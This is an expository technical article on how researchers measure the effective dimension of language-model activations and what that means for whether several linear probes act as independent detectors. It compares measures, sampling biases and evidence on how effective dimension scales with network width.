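# Effective dimensionality of neural activation spaces and the independence of linear probe directions

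## Linear probes, activation covariance and measures of effective dimension

A linear probe is a classifier that detects a property of what a neural network is processing by taking a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Probes take little compute to fit and almost none to run, and they often work on language models. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) cites several studies in which probes on intermediate layers reliably tell harmful from harmless content. Probes also make mistakes, and a common remedy for an unreliable detector is to add more detectors and average their outputs. This helps to the extent that the detectors fail on different inputs, which raises the question of whether ten probes with nearly perpendicular weight vectors are ten independent detectors.

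The angles between the weights are not enough to determine this, because a probe's output depends on both its weights and the activations they multiply. If the activations vary mostly along one direction, two perpendicular probes that both point partly along it will give nearly the same output. The *effective dimension* is the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. Researchers measure it in several ways, which sometimes share a name and can give results that differ by a factor of a thousand on the same data.

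### Activations, probes and scores

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers, the *activation*, for each token (a word or a piece of a word) or for the input as a whole. The *width*, $d$, is the number of coordinates in that vector, which is 4,096 in the Llama 3 language model that Chun and colleagues examined. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers often read activations from the *residual stream*, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

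"The activation at layer 14" can refer to several different vectors, so two dimensions reported for the same layer may not describe the same one. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, read the residual stream at three sites within each block: before the attention step, which brings in information from other tokens; after the network adds the attention output; and after it adds the output of the feed-forward step, which works on each token separately. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, measure inside the feed-forward step, where the vector is usually a few times wider than the residual stream.

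A linear probe turns an activation $x$ into a score

$$s = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b,$$

where the vector $w$ is the probe direction and $b$ is a constant. A score above some threshold counts as a detection. Two numbers describe how well a probe works. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is coin-flipping and 1 is a perfect ranking. The *separation*, $d'$, is the gap between the mean scores of the two classes divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class. (It has nothing to do with the width $d$.) When the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal spread, one number determines the other: a separation of 1 gives an AUROC of about 0.76, and a separation of 2 gives about 0.92.

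For two probes with directions $u$ and $v$, the *raw cosine* is the ordinary cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nobody needs to run the network to compute it. The *score correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the two probes' scores over a set of inputs, and it does require running the network on those inputs.

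When two probes target the same concept, the correlation between their scores reflects both the concept, whose presence should raise both scores, and any errors the probes share. Consider two probes that each have a separation of 2 and whose scores are uncorrelated within each class. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the class difference contributes as much variance to each score as the scatter within a class does. Both probes share the contribution from the class difference, so their score correlation is 0.5 even though their errors are unrelated. Their *error correlation*, which is the score correlation among inputs of the same class, is zero, and this is the quantity that bears on whether an average of probes will beat a single one.

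### Covariance and its eigenvalues

The *activation covariance* connects probe directions to score correlations. Given activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$, it is the $d$ by $d$ matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top.$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The variance of a probe's score is $u^\top\Sigma u$, and the covariance between two probes' scores is $u^\top\Sigma v$. The score correlation is therefore

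$$\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}.$$

This is a cosine with $u^\top\Sigma v$ in place of the inner product $u \cdot v$. It is usually called the *covariance-weighted cosine* or Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It exactly equals the score correlation over the inputs used to compute $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma$ is computed from only one class, it equals the error correlation for that class.

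The two cosines can differ widely even in an activation space of width 2. Suppose the first coordinate has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 0. One probe adds the coordinates, $u = (1, 1)$, and the other subtracts the second from the first, $v = (1, -1)$. Their raw cosine is 0. Each score has variance 101, and the covariance between the scores is 100 − 1 = 99, so the score correlation is 99/101, or 0.98. The correlation is high because the probes differ only in the sign of the second coordinate, which contributes just 1 of the 101 units of variance in each score.

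The raw cosine and the covariance-weighted cosine agree for every pair of directions only when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that the variance is the same in all directions (*isotropy*). *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) reports that researchers widely agree that language models are not isotropic, with a few "outlier dimensions" having far more variance than the rest.

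Any covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, or principal components, along which the activations are uncorrelated. The variance along each eigenvector is its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvalues, sorted as $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots \geq \lambda_d \geq 0$, form the *spectrum*. Their sum is the total variance, which equals the *trace* of $\Sigma$, the sum of its diagonal entries.

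Many papers instead compute the *singular values* $\sigma_i$ of the matrix whose rows are the $n$ activations. If the mean activation has been subtracted from every row, the covariance eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/(n-1)$. The eigenvalues are therefore variances, and the singular values are proportional to standard deviations. One popular measure of dimension gives very different results depending on which of the two it uses.

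### The measures

Del Giudice (2020) defines the effective dimension of a set of variables as the number of perpendicular, equal-variance dimensions equivalent to their covariance structure. This number need not be whole. The definition covers most of the measures in use, which differ in their criterion for equivalence.

Matrix rank, the number of non-zero eigenvalues, is a poor measure of the effective dimension of data. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) gives two reasons. First, rank counts all non-zero eigenvalues equally, so a spectrum with one large eigenvalue and many tiny ones can have the same rank as one whose eigenvalues are all equal. Second, in floating-point arithmetic, rank depends on an arbitrary threshold for "zero", and slight noise can push eigenvalues across it.

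The *participation ratio* (PR) is a softer count:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, PR is exactly $k$. Chun and colleagues point out that PR has an advantage over rank because one extra tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but changes PR only slightly. Let $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ be the share of the variance along direction $i$. Then $1/\mathrm{PR}$ is the sum of the squared shares, so PR is at most $1/p_1^2$. If a single direction has half the variance, PR is at most 4, however many other directions there are. Jha and Reagen call PR the "hard rank" because of this sensitivity to spikes.

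Rudman and Eickhoff's measure of isotropy, IsoScore*, is a rescaled PR. Computing it from the activations takes seven steps, but substituting the steps into one another reduces the score to $(\mathrm{PR}-1)/(d-1)$. Jha and Reagen use the same formula to rescale PR to the range from 0 to 1.

*Entropy rank* uses the same shares differently:

$$\text{entropy rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

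The sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is high when they are even. The exponential converts the entropy into a count, so $k$ equal shares again give $k$. Squaring small shares shrinks them far more than weighting them by their logarithms does, so a long tail of weak directions adds much more to entropy rank than to PR. Jha and Reagen call entropy rank the "soft rank".

Papers more often call it "effective rank", after Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007). Roy and Vetterli defined it using a singular value decomposition, and some later work, including *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) and Tokui and colleagues, also takes $p_i$ to be the shares of the singular values. Other work, including Jha and Reagen and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), uses the shares of the covariance eigenvalues.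 Both versions equal $k$ for $k$ equal values, and neither can exceed the exact rank, as *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) notes for the singular-value version. When the nonzero values are unequal, the two versions can differ widely. The singular-value version is always at least as high, because taking square roots of the eigenvalues makes the shares more even.

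How much higher the singular-value figure is depends on the spectrum. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) computed both figures on the same activations from a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model of width 1,024, and got 1.06 from the eigenvalues and 120 from the singular values. One direction held 99.5% of the variance in that layer. The model was unmodified and healthy, but the first number could be read as a sign that the layer had collapsed, and the second as a sign that it used a hundred directions.

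A more familiar approach is to sort the principal components by variance and count how many it takes to reach 95% or 99% of the total. This count is easy to interpret for compression, because it is the number of components one must keep for a given loss of variance. However, it depends on the chosen threshold and doesn't measure how unevenly the variance is spread among the components counted. The terminology is inconsistent here too, as *DOTRESIZE* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2026) uses "effective rank" for the 99% count.

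The trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, $\sum_i\lambda_i/\lambda_1$, is at the other extreme. It depends only on the total variance and the variance along the top direction. Wang reports its inverse, the share of the total variance that lies in that direction.

Four of these measures belong to one family and have a fixed order. For any spectrum of eigenvalues,

$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1} \;\leq\; \mathrm{PR} \;\leq\; \text{entropy rank} \;\leq\; \text{rank}.$$

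These four measures correspond to the Rényi entropies of the variance shares of order infinity, two, one and zero. Rényi entropies are a family that generalises Shannon entropy. Lower orders give more weight to directions with little variance. No measure is correct in general, and a statement such as "the layer has effective dimension 50" means little unless the measure is specified.

TwoNN, a nearest-neighbour method that Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead estimates dimension from the distances between each data point and its two nearest neighbours. It divides the larger distance by the smaller. If the points lie evenly on a surface of dimension $m$, this ratio exceeds a value $r$ with probability $r^{-m}$, so TwoNN can estimate $m$ from the observed ratios. The surface may be curved, and the estimate does not depend on how many coordinates it bends through.

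That makes it the wrong tool for questions about linear probes. Let an angle $\theta$ vary uniformly round a circle, and let the activation consist of $\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos2\theta, \sin2\theta$ and so on up to $\cos50\theta, \sin50\theta$. The points form a closed curve, with a manifold dimension of 1. All 100 coordinates have variance one half and no two of them correlate, so the participation ratio is 100. Two perpendicular probes on this curve have uncorrelated scores in spite of its being one-dimensional. (Their scores are still not independent in the strict sense, since one angle fixes both. A correlation of zero rules out only a linear relation.)

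TwoNN is also sensitive to noise. In a simulation with known local dimension and added noise, Chun and colleagues found that it considerably overestimated the dimension, because noise scatters close neighbours in every direction. They instead compute a participation ratio, corrected for small samples, using only the points inside a small ball.

### One spectrum of width 4,096

An invented spectrum makes the differences concrete. Let a layer of width 4,096 have one eigenvalue of 1,000, then 99 eigenvalues of 10, then 3,996 of 0.1. The total variance is 1,000 + 990 + 399.6 = 2,389.6. The top direction holds 42% of it, the 99 middle directions hold 41%, and the long tail holds the remaining 17%. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is 1,000,000 + 9,900 + 40, or about 1,009,940, so

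$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{2{,}389.6^2}{1{,}009{,}940} \approx 5.7.$$

The table gives the other measures for this spectrum, and for what remains after someone removes the top direction or the tail.

| Measure | Full spectrum | Without the top direction | Without the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ÷ largest eigenvalue | 2.4 | 139 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 5.7 | 194 | 3.9 |
| Entropy rank, eigenvalues | 75 | 522 | 20 |
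| Entropy rank, singular values | about 2,970 | about 3,160 | 88 |
| Components for 95% of variance | about 2,900 | about 3,400 | 91 |
| Components for 99% of variance | about 3,860 | about 3,960 | 99 |

In the first column, the effective dimension of the same layer ranges from 2 to nearly 4,000, depending on the measure. The participation ratio (PR) is low because of a single direction out of 4,096, and removing that direction raises PR more than thirtyfold. The 95% count barely changes when that direction is removed, but it is sensitive to the tail. The top 100 directions hold only 83% of the variance, so reaching 95% takes about 2,800 more directions, each with variance 0.1. Removing the tail lowers the count from about 2,900 to 91, while PR falls from 5.7 to 3.9.

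The square root matters just as much for the participation ratio, which some authors apply to singular values. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) does this for a matrix of regression coefficients. With singular values, the participation ratio of the full spectrum above would be about 1,080 instead of 5.7.

Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from earlier work by Gao and others that if the participation ratio is N, the first N components typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance. In this example, the rule holds without the top direction, where 194 components cover 72%, but fails on the full spectrum, where the first six cover 44%. A low participation ratio can mean either that the activations occupy a handful of directions or that they occupy a hundred or more, with far more variance along one than along the others.

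The second column, called the *reduced example* below, is a useful baseline. It has 99 eigenvalues of 10 and 3,996 of 0.1, which give a participation ratio of about 194.

### How the measurement changes the answer

The activation covariance depends on both the network and the set of inputs. If the inputs fall into groups, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance between the group means. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* sets out this decomposition for texts from several language models. Effective dimension does not add in this way, and pooling groups can raise or lower it. Two groups that each spread over a different set of 50 directions can have a pooled effective dimension of 100, but a large gap between the group means can bring it below that of either group.

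Suppose the reduced example describes activations on prose and, separately, activations on computer code, but the two means lie 63.2 units apart along the missing direction. Pooling equal amounts of each adds a variance of $63.2^2/4 \approx 1{,}000$ along that direction, which matches the top eigenvalue of the full spectrum. The participation ratio falls from 194 to 5.7, although the spread within prose and within code is unchanged. Pooling positive and negative examples of a probe's target concept in a test set has the same effect, which is another reason to distinguish error correlation from score correlation.

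Omitting centring, the subtraction of the mean activation, has a similar effect. The singular values of uncentred activations reflect $\Sigma + \bar{x}\bar{x}^\top$, up to a factor close to 1, so a mean far from the origin looks like one more strong direction. A mean of length 31.6 along the missing direction would again give the reduced example the full spectrum. For probes this is an artefact, because adding the same vector to every activation shifts all of a probe's scores by the same constant, which does not change their correlation with another probe's scores.

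Papers differ on whether to centre the data by subtracting the mean before computing effective dimension. The original definition of RankMe, a widely used measure of rank based on the entropy of the singular values, leaves the mean in, and the procedure that Tokui and colleagues describe has no centring step. Wang shows that the choice can reverse a conclusion. By the end of three training runs with a badly set learning rate, the centred measure had fallen in all three, but the uncentred measure had risen in two.

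The mean has also led to mistaken conclusions about isotropy. Earlier researchers measured isotropy by the average cosine between activations (not between probe directions), found values near 1 in language models such as GPT-2, and concluded that activations lie in a "narrow cone". Rudman and Eickhoff object that, whatever the shape of the distribution, this average approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and is 0 when the mean is zero. Even a perfectly isotropic distribution can score near 1 if its mean is far enough from the origin.

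The covariance also depends on which tokens are included. Transformers produce *massive activations*, enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, which can dominate the covariance despite being rare. If one token in a thousand has a value of 1,000 along the missing direction and all the others have 0, the variance along it is 999, which gives the same full spectrum as the two earlier examples. According to Wang, the 99.5% direction in Qwen3-0.6B is a case of this kind. Dividing each token's activation by its root-mean-square size puts such tokens on the same scale as the rest, and it raised the eigenvalue-based entropy rank in that layer from 1.06 to 309. But normalising changes the vectors, so a rank computed on normalised activations gives no assurance about a probe fitted to raw ones.

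The three constructions have the same spectrum, and therefore the same effective dimension, but they affect the correlation between two probes' scores differently. The displaced mean does not affect it. The gap between prose and code makes the scores move together on mixed traffic, but has no effect when all the traffic is prose. The massive tokens produce a correlation that comes almost entirely from one token in a thousand, so it does not appear in the scores of a monitor that skips those tokens.

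Studies also differ, less obviously, in which tokens they use and how they combine them. Chun and colleagues take the last token of each sentence, while Wang uses every token except padding. Tokui and colleagues decompose each 32,000-token prompt separately and average the singular values over prompts and runs before computing the entropy. Their figure therefore describes the spread of tokens within a prompt and leaves out most of what distinguishes one prompt from another. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) applies entropy rank to a covariance matrix between token positions, which has one row and column per token. The formula and name are the same, but the result has no bearing on how many directions of activation space are in use.

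Sample size limits any measure of effective dimension based on the covariance spectrum. After subtracting the mean, $n$ activations sum to zero, so the last one follows from the others and the covariance has at most $n-1$ non-zero eigenvalues. The Llama 3 experiment by Chun and colleagues uses one activation from each of 483 sentences, so no such measure can exceed 482, even though each activation has 4,096 coordinates. Using every token instead of one vector per text raises the limit without requiring more texts. Wang obtains about 31,000 activations from 256 texts this way. However, activations from neighbouring tokens are similar, so these 31,000 hold less information than activations from 31,000 separate texts would.

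Estimates go wrong well below the ceiling. For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate law for the value one gets by simply applying the formula to a sample of $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons:

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

The term in $Q$ accounts for brain recordings that capture only a small fraction of the neurons. Every coordinate of a language model's activations can be read, so only the term in $P$ remains. The reduced example, whose true participation ratio is 194, would appear to have a ratio of about 139 with 483 inputs and about 38 with 48. The full spectrum is affected much less. Its true ratio is 5.7, and the same formula gives about 5 even with 48 inputs, although this case falls outside the derivation's assumptions of large dimensions and activations of similar length.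 Small samples therefore shrink the differences between layers, so that with 48 inputs, two layers with true ratios of 5.7 and 194 would appear to have ratios of about 5 and 38.

The bias enters through both the numerator and the denominator of PR. Each is an average over combinations of inputs, including combinations in which the same input appears twice. These repeats usually inflate the denominator more than the numerator, so the ratio is too low. Chun and colleagues average only over distinct inputs in both, with a similar restriction on neurons, and their corrected estimate stays nearly constant as the sample shrinks. On a tenth of the Llama 3 sentences, the uncorrected formula gave values that were far too low but followed roughly the right profile across layers, so relative comparisons at equal sample size are safer than absolute values.

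Rudman and Eickhoff found the same bias in IsoScore, the predecessor of their own score. They drew samples from a known 768-dimensional distribution with a true participation ratio of 666. For a sample of 700 points, the law above predicts a participation ratio of about 341, roughly half the true value. They address the bias with *shrinkage*, which mixes the covariance of the small sample with that of a much larger one. This works only if a larger sample of the same kind of data exists.

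*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* computes entropy rank separately for each batch of tokens and reports the mean. The entropy rank of a batch cannot exceed the batch size or the width, whichever is smaller, so the mean cannot exceed that limit either. Averaging over more batches makes the figure more stable but does not bring it closer to the dimension of the whole data set.

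## How effective dimension compares with network width

A wider layer has more dimensions, but its activations may not vary along all of them. Researchers usually express the relation as a power law, in which the effective dimension is proportional to $\text{width}^{\beta}$, so doubling the width multiplies the effective dimension by $2^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the effective dimension stays a constant fraction of the width, and if $\beta$ is 0, it does not change with width. The exponent depends on how effective dimension is measured, because a layer can gain many low-variance directions without gaining any high-variance ones.

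### Widening the feed-forward layers

The best-controlled evidence comes from small models. Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style language models with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters from scratch on C4, a corpus of web text, and varied the width of the feed-forward step. This step expands each token's activation into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back into the residual stream. The residual stream stayed 512 wide in the smallest model and 768 in the other two, while they tested eight feed-forward widths from 1 to 8 times that. They computed the covariance of the longer vector just before it was projected back, using every token in a training batch.

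Entropy rank grew almost in proportion to the feed-forward width, with exponents of about 0.87, 1.07 and 0.87 for the three model sizes. The exponents for the participation ratio (PR) were about 0.44, 0.60 and 0.41. Doubling the width therefore roughly doubled the entropy rank but raised PR by a third to a half. Jha and Reagen call this "tail-first growth" because most of the added directions have little variance.

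The exponents for PR are much less certain than those for entropy rank. In the 70M model, PR was 11 at the narrowest width, still 11 at six times that width, and 48 at seven times. A power law fits this jump poorly. The confidence intervals for the 70M and 250M exponents (±0.78 and ±0.67) include both 0 (no growth) and 1 (growth proportional to width).

The models above apply layer normalisation, which rescales activations, before each step. Jha and Reagen have firmer evidence from models that place it differently. With normalisation after each step, the PR exponents were 0.56 ± 0.36 at 70M and 0.52 ± 0.29 at 130M. With a mixture of the two placements, the exponent was 0.57 ± 0.32 at 250M. All three intervals exclude 0 and 1, so PR grew with width in these models, but less than proportionally.

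In models with 250M parameters, normalising after each step made training fail at larger widths. Most of the variance collapsed into one or two directions, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 27 to more than 1,400. Constraining the size of the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse and lowered perplexity to about 24 at four times the residual width. How much of the added width a network uses therefore depends partly on how it normalises its activations and weights.

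Both measures come from the same networks, so the ratio of entropy rank to PR is more informative than the separate fits. In the original models, with feed-forward widths of one, four and eight times the residual width, this ratio was about 10, 25 and 22 respectively. The tail grew faster than the strong directions as the width first quadrupled, and after that the two grew at similar rates.

To see why the measures diverge, suppose that the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^{-1.2}$. This exponent is in the middle of the range that Jha and Reagen give as typical for LLaMA activations. Widening the layer then adds smaller and smaller eigenvalues without changing the existing ones. The table compares the values calculated from this spectrum with the measured values for the two models whose feed-forward width went from 768 to 6,144.

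| Measure | Power law | 130M model | 250M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace ÷ largest eigenvalue | 4.3 → 4.7 | | |
| Participation ratio | 13 → 16 | 14 → 53 | 20 → 80 |
| Entropy rank, eigenvalues | 62 → 127 | 135 → 1,257 | 221 → 1,777 |
| Components for 95% of variance | about 360 → 1,860 | | |

With this power law, an eightfold widening multiplies the 95% count by five and the entropy rank by two, but raises PR by only a fifth. PR cannot exceed about 23 at any width, because the added eigenvalues are too small to matter once squared. Entropy rank also has a limit, about 1,180, which is far above its value at any width in the table.

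Measured ranks grew faster than this, and measured entropy ranks were higher from the start. Real spectra therefore have heavier tails than the power law, and widening the layer changes the shape of the whole spectrum as well as extending its tail.

These results concern feed-forward layers, whereas many probes read the residual stream. At the largest feed-forward width, the 250M model's feed-forward vector had an entropy rank of 1,777. The layer then projects that vector into a residual stream of width 768, so the entropy rank of the layer's output cannot exceed 768.

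### Residual streams of eighteen models

None of these experiments includes a comparable sweep for the residual stream, so the evidence comes from comparing existing models, which also differ in depth, training data and architecture. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and residual widths from 2,880 to 8,192. Eight were base models, trained only to predict text, and ten were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt contributed one activation per layer, from its last token.

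Guda divides this activation into four parts. The first is the *prediction direction*, the vector that the output layer associates with the token the model is about to predict. After removing the component along this direction, Guda groups the leading principal components of what is left into one block and the next ones into a second block. The fourth part is the remainder, which still spans thousands of dimensions. Guda calls the prediction direction and the two blocks together the "prediction interface".

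On a set of tightly constrained prompts that asked for one-word answers, the leading block had an average PR of 3.97 in the instruction-tuned models and ranged from 2.89 to 7.21 in the base models. The second block averaged 10.5 in the instruction-tuned models. Neither block's PR correlated significantly with width in those models, but ten models are too few to rule out a correlation. The observed correlation of 0.27 for the leading block is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

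The remainder had a PR between 33 and 65 in the instruction-tuned models. The two widest models, with a width of 8,192, had PRs of 36 and 43, while the two narrowest, at 2,880, had PRs of 48 and 65. Guda concludes that added width gives the residual stream more room without raising its effective dimension.

The name "prediction interface" is misleading because Guda selects the components of both blocks for their variance across prompts, not for their influence on the prediction. The prediction direction lies about 84° from the main axes of variance and accounts for little of the variance. The two blocks are therefore close to the leading principal components of the whole residual stream. Guda acknowledges that a different reference direction might have given the same result.

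Guda also uses PR to set the number of components in the leading block, taking the PR of everything except the prediction direction and rounding it to a whole number. This number averaged 4 on the constrained prompts. A block's PR can't exceed its number of components, so the single-digit result follows largely from nearly the whole residual stream having a PR of about 4 on these prompts.

Removing a few strong directions from the stream can leave a remainder with a far higher PR than the whole stream, as in the invented spectrum of the previous section.

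### How far the prompts limit the result

The constrained set has 224 prompts, so no PR computed from it can exceed 223. All of Guda's values are well below that limit, but the set contains only 14 distinct questions, each in 16 wordings that combine four two-way choices, such as whether to paraphrase the question or add a cluttered preamble. If the question and the four choices each made a separate, additive contribution to the activation, all 224 activations would vary around their mean in at most 17 dimensions. A low PR on such prompts is therefore weak evidence about what the network does on ordinary text.

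The sample-size law in the previous section gives a rough correction. If the 224 inputs were independent, measured values of 33 and 65 would correspond to true values of about 39 and 91, so the sample understates differences between models. The real correction should be larger, because 16 wordings of one question are not independent inputs.

Guda also used 96 open-ended prompts, each the opening of a short narrative. On these, the leading block's PR averaged 13.6, more than three times its value on the constrained prompts, and ranged from 5.9 to 23.4 across models. Guda argues that this increase shows the measure had not saturated. This is a good argument in the case of the leading block, whose PR again did not grow with width.

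The argument is weaker for the remainder on the open-ended prompts. Guda's interventions used 80 of these 96 prompts, and the two blocks took 28 components in every instruction-tuned model. The remainder therefore has at most 67 non-zero eigenvalues if all 96 prompts define the components, or 51 if only the 80 do. Its PR ranged from 33 to 51, so these limits would have left little room for it to grow with width.

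Comparing a smaller and a larger model from the same family removes some of the differences in architecture and training. The table gives the PR of the remainder for such pairs on the constrained prompts.

| Family | Width | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B → 70B | 4,096 → 8,192 | 47 → 55 | 40 → 36 |
| Qwen, 14B → 72B | 5,120 → 8,192 | 54 → 64 | 46 → 43 |
| Gemma, 9B → 27B | 3,584 → 4,608 | 38 → 60 | 34 → 33 |

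The larger model has the higher value in all three base pairs and the lower value in all three instruction-tuned pairs, but most of these differences are no larger than the variation between layers of a single model. The claim that the remainder does not grow with width is therefore reasonable for the instruction-tuned models but unsettled for the base models.

Guda also cites Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni (2023), who found that the dimension of activations in the OPT family stayed around 10 as width increased from 1,024 to 4,096. Their estimator uses nearest neighbours, as TwoNN does, so the result adds little to the evidence about linear probes.

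### Effective dimension and the structure of the data

PR changed more when the prompts changed than when the width did, which suggests that effective dimension partly reflects how many things vary among the inputs. Nobody knows that number in advance for ordinary text. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, trained small transformers on synthetic sequences for which they could calculate it.

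Several simple random automata, called agents, generate the sequences. In one arrangement, modelled on the game of telephone, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. To predict the next token well, a network must track the probability of each agent's possible hidden states. Each agent has nine relevant states, and their probabilities sum to one, so eight numbers describe the network's uncertainty about one agent. Tracking $N$ agents separately takes $8N$ numbers, whereas a general distribution over their joint states takes $9^N - 1$. With five agents, the totals are 40 and 59,048.

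Ehrlich and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 80% and 95% of the variance in the final layer of the residual stream. For three, four and five agents, both counts were within one component of the number calculated for tracking each agent separately. Tracking the agents jointly would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many components at the 95% threshold. The networks used the more compact, separate representation, and their effective dimension grew with the number of agents.

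In a second experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues used the same process but hid one agent's tokens from the network. Optimal prediction then requires about 22 dimensions instead of 8, because the network can no longer track the agents separately. The trained networks needed 16 components on average to reach 95% of the variance when they saw all the tokens, and 27 when some were hidden. The count rose in all ten comparisons, although individual networks varied widely.

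These comparisons between data-generating processes show that the process strongly affects the effective dimension of a network that predicts it well. They do not by themselves show that a wider network would use the same number of directions, because they do not compare widths. Ehrlich and colleagues also caution that counting principal components can miss features in *superposition*, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

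### Why a few directions have most of the variance

If only a few factors vary, many directions will have little variance, but this does not explain why a single direction can have 99.5% of the variance, as in the Qwen layer of the previous section. Centring removes the effect of a large mean activation, but not the effects of outlier coordinates or of tokens with exceptionally large activations.

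The basic design of a transformer doesn't favour any coordinate of the residual stream, so rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But training produces coordinates with unusual statistics, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), whom Guda cites, attribute partly to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights. A coordinate with far more variance than the others can be almost a principal component by itself.

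Exceptionally large activations occur most often at the first token of a text. This token is often also an *attention sink*, meaning that attention heads give it much of their weight regardless of its content. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) report in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that the norm at this position spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and by a factor of 11 at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b.

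They also show how much one position can distort a summary of a whole network. *Effective depth* is their estimate of how many statistically distinct states the residual stream passes through between its first and last layers. They computed it for sixteen models from 10,000 passages of educational web text, averaging the activations over each passage. They then compared each result with the value for a network whose layers all make uncorrelated changes. Llama-3.1-8B was 24% below this reference value, and 41% below it when they left out the first position. Gemma-3-12b was the only model above the reference, by 18%, but it was 27% to 42% below after each correction for large activations.

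Large first-token activations also help explain *compression valleys*, runs of layers in which the effective dimension dips. According to Gahtan and colleagues, Queipo-de Llano and colleagues (2026) showed that the two come from the same mechanism. As in the massive-token example of the previous section, PR falls when the first token's activation grows, even if no other token's activation changes. A low PR in the middle layers therefore does not show that later tokens have fewer directions there that a probe could use.

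Such tokens probably contribute little to Guda's results. Guda cites Sun and colleagues' (2024) finding that massive activations stay roughly constant across inputs. These activations add a lot of variance when a researcher pools all positions, because the first token differs enormously from the rest, but very little when each prompt contributes only its last token. The same model can therefore have a PR near 1 over all tokens and a much higher PR over final tokens.

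The residual stream carries an uneven spectrum from one layer to the next. Because the stream is a running sum, neighbouring layers share most of their content. Even if all $L$ layers made uncorrelated changes, the effective depth would be only $2L/(L+1)$, which is always less than 2. Gahtan and colleagues measured effective depths between 1.15 and 2.30 in the models with 7 billion or more parameters, which have 32 to 64 layers. The five depths over which Guda averages are therefore far from five independent measurements. Effective depth can be this low even when most layers contribute something distinct, because the running sum hides their contributions.

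The geometry can also change during training, by an amount that varies between model families. In three sizes of OLMo-2, effective depth was already 40% to 41% below the reference at the first checkpoint after initialisation and stayed near there through 5 trillion tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap shrank from 44% at 2 billion tokens to 26% at 300 billion. These figures describe similarity between layers, not the effective dimension of one layer. Jha and Reagen tracked effective dimension in their 130M model and found that the relation between rank and feed-forward width settled after about 5,000 training steps. Before that, an exponent may reflect training progress as much as layer width.

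### Low variance and causal importance

A network with a PR of 4 can still depend heavily on its other directions. Guda tested this by altering parts of the activation and observing how the output changed. Randomly shuffling the remainder's coordinates and flipping their signs at an early layer, which preserves the remainder's length, changed the next-token distribution by an average KL divergence of 2.85 (identical distributions have a divergence of zero). Randomly rotating the leading block produced a divergence of only 0.05, and rotating the second block produced 0.04.

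When the models then continued a more varied set of prompts, scrambling the remainder left only 6% of the outputs unchanged. Most of the altered outputs were still coherent, and only 2.5% of all outputs were degenerate. Halving the remainder's length without changing its direction left 39% unchanged. The remainder is therefore necessary for the models' normal output, even though it has the least variance per direction of any part of the residual stream.

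However, the size of the effect does not show that each low-variance direction matters, because the comparison is between totals, and the remainder has thousands of dimensions while the leading block has about four. The remainder also contains most of the mean activation, because Guda chooses the two blocks by how prompts differ from one another. The mean has no variance, but scrambling it moves every activation far from its usual region, which may cause some of the damage.

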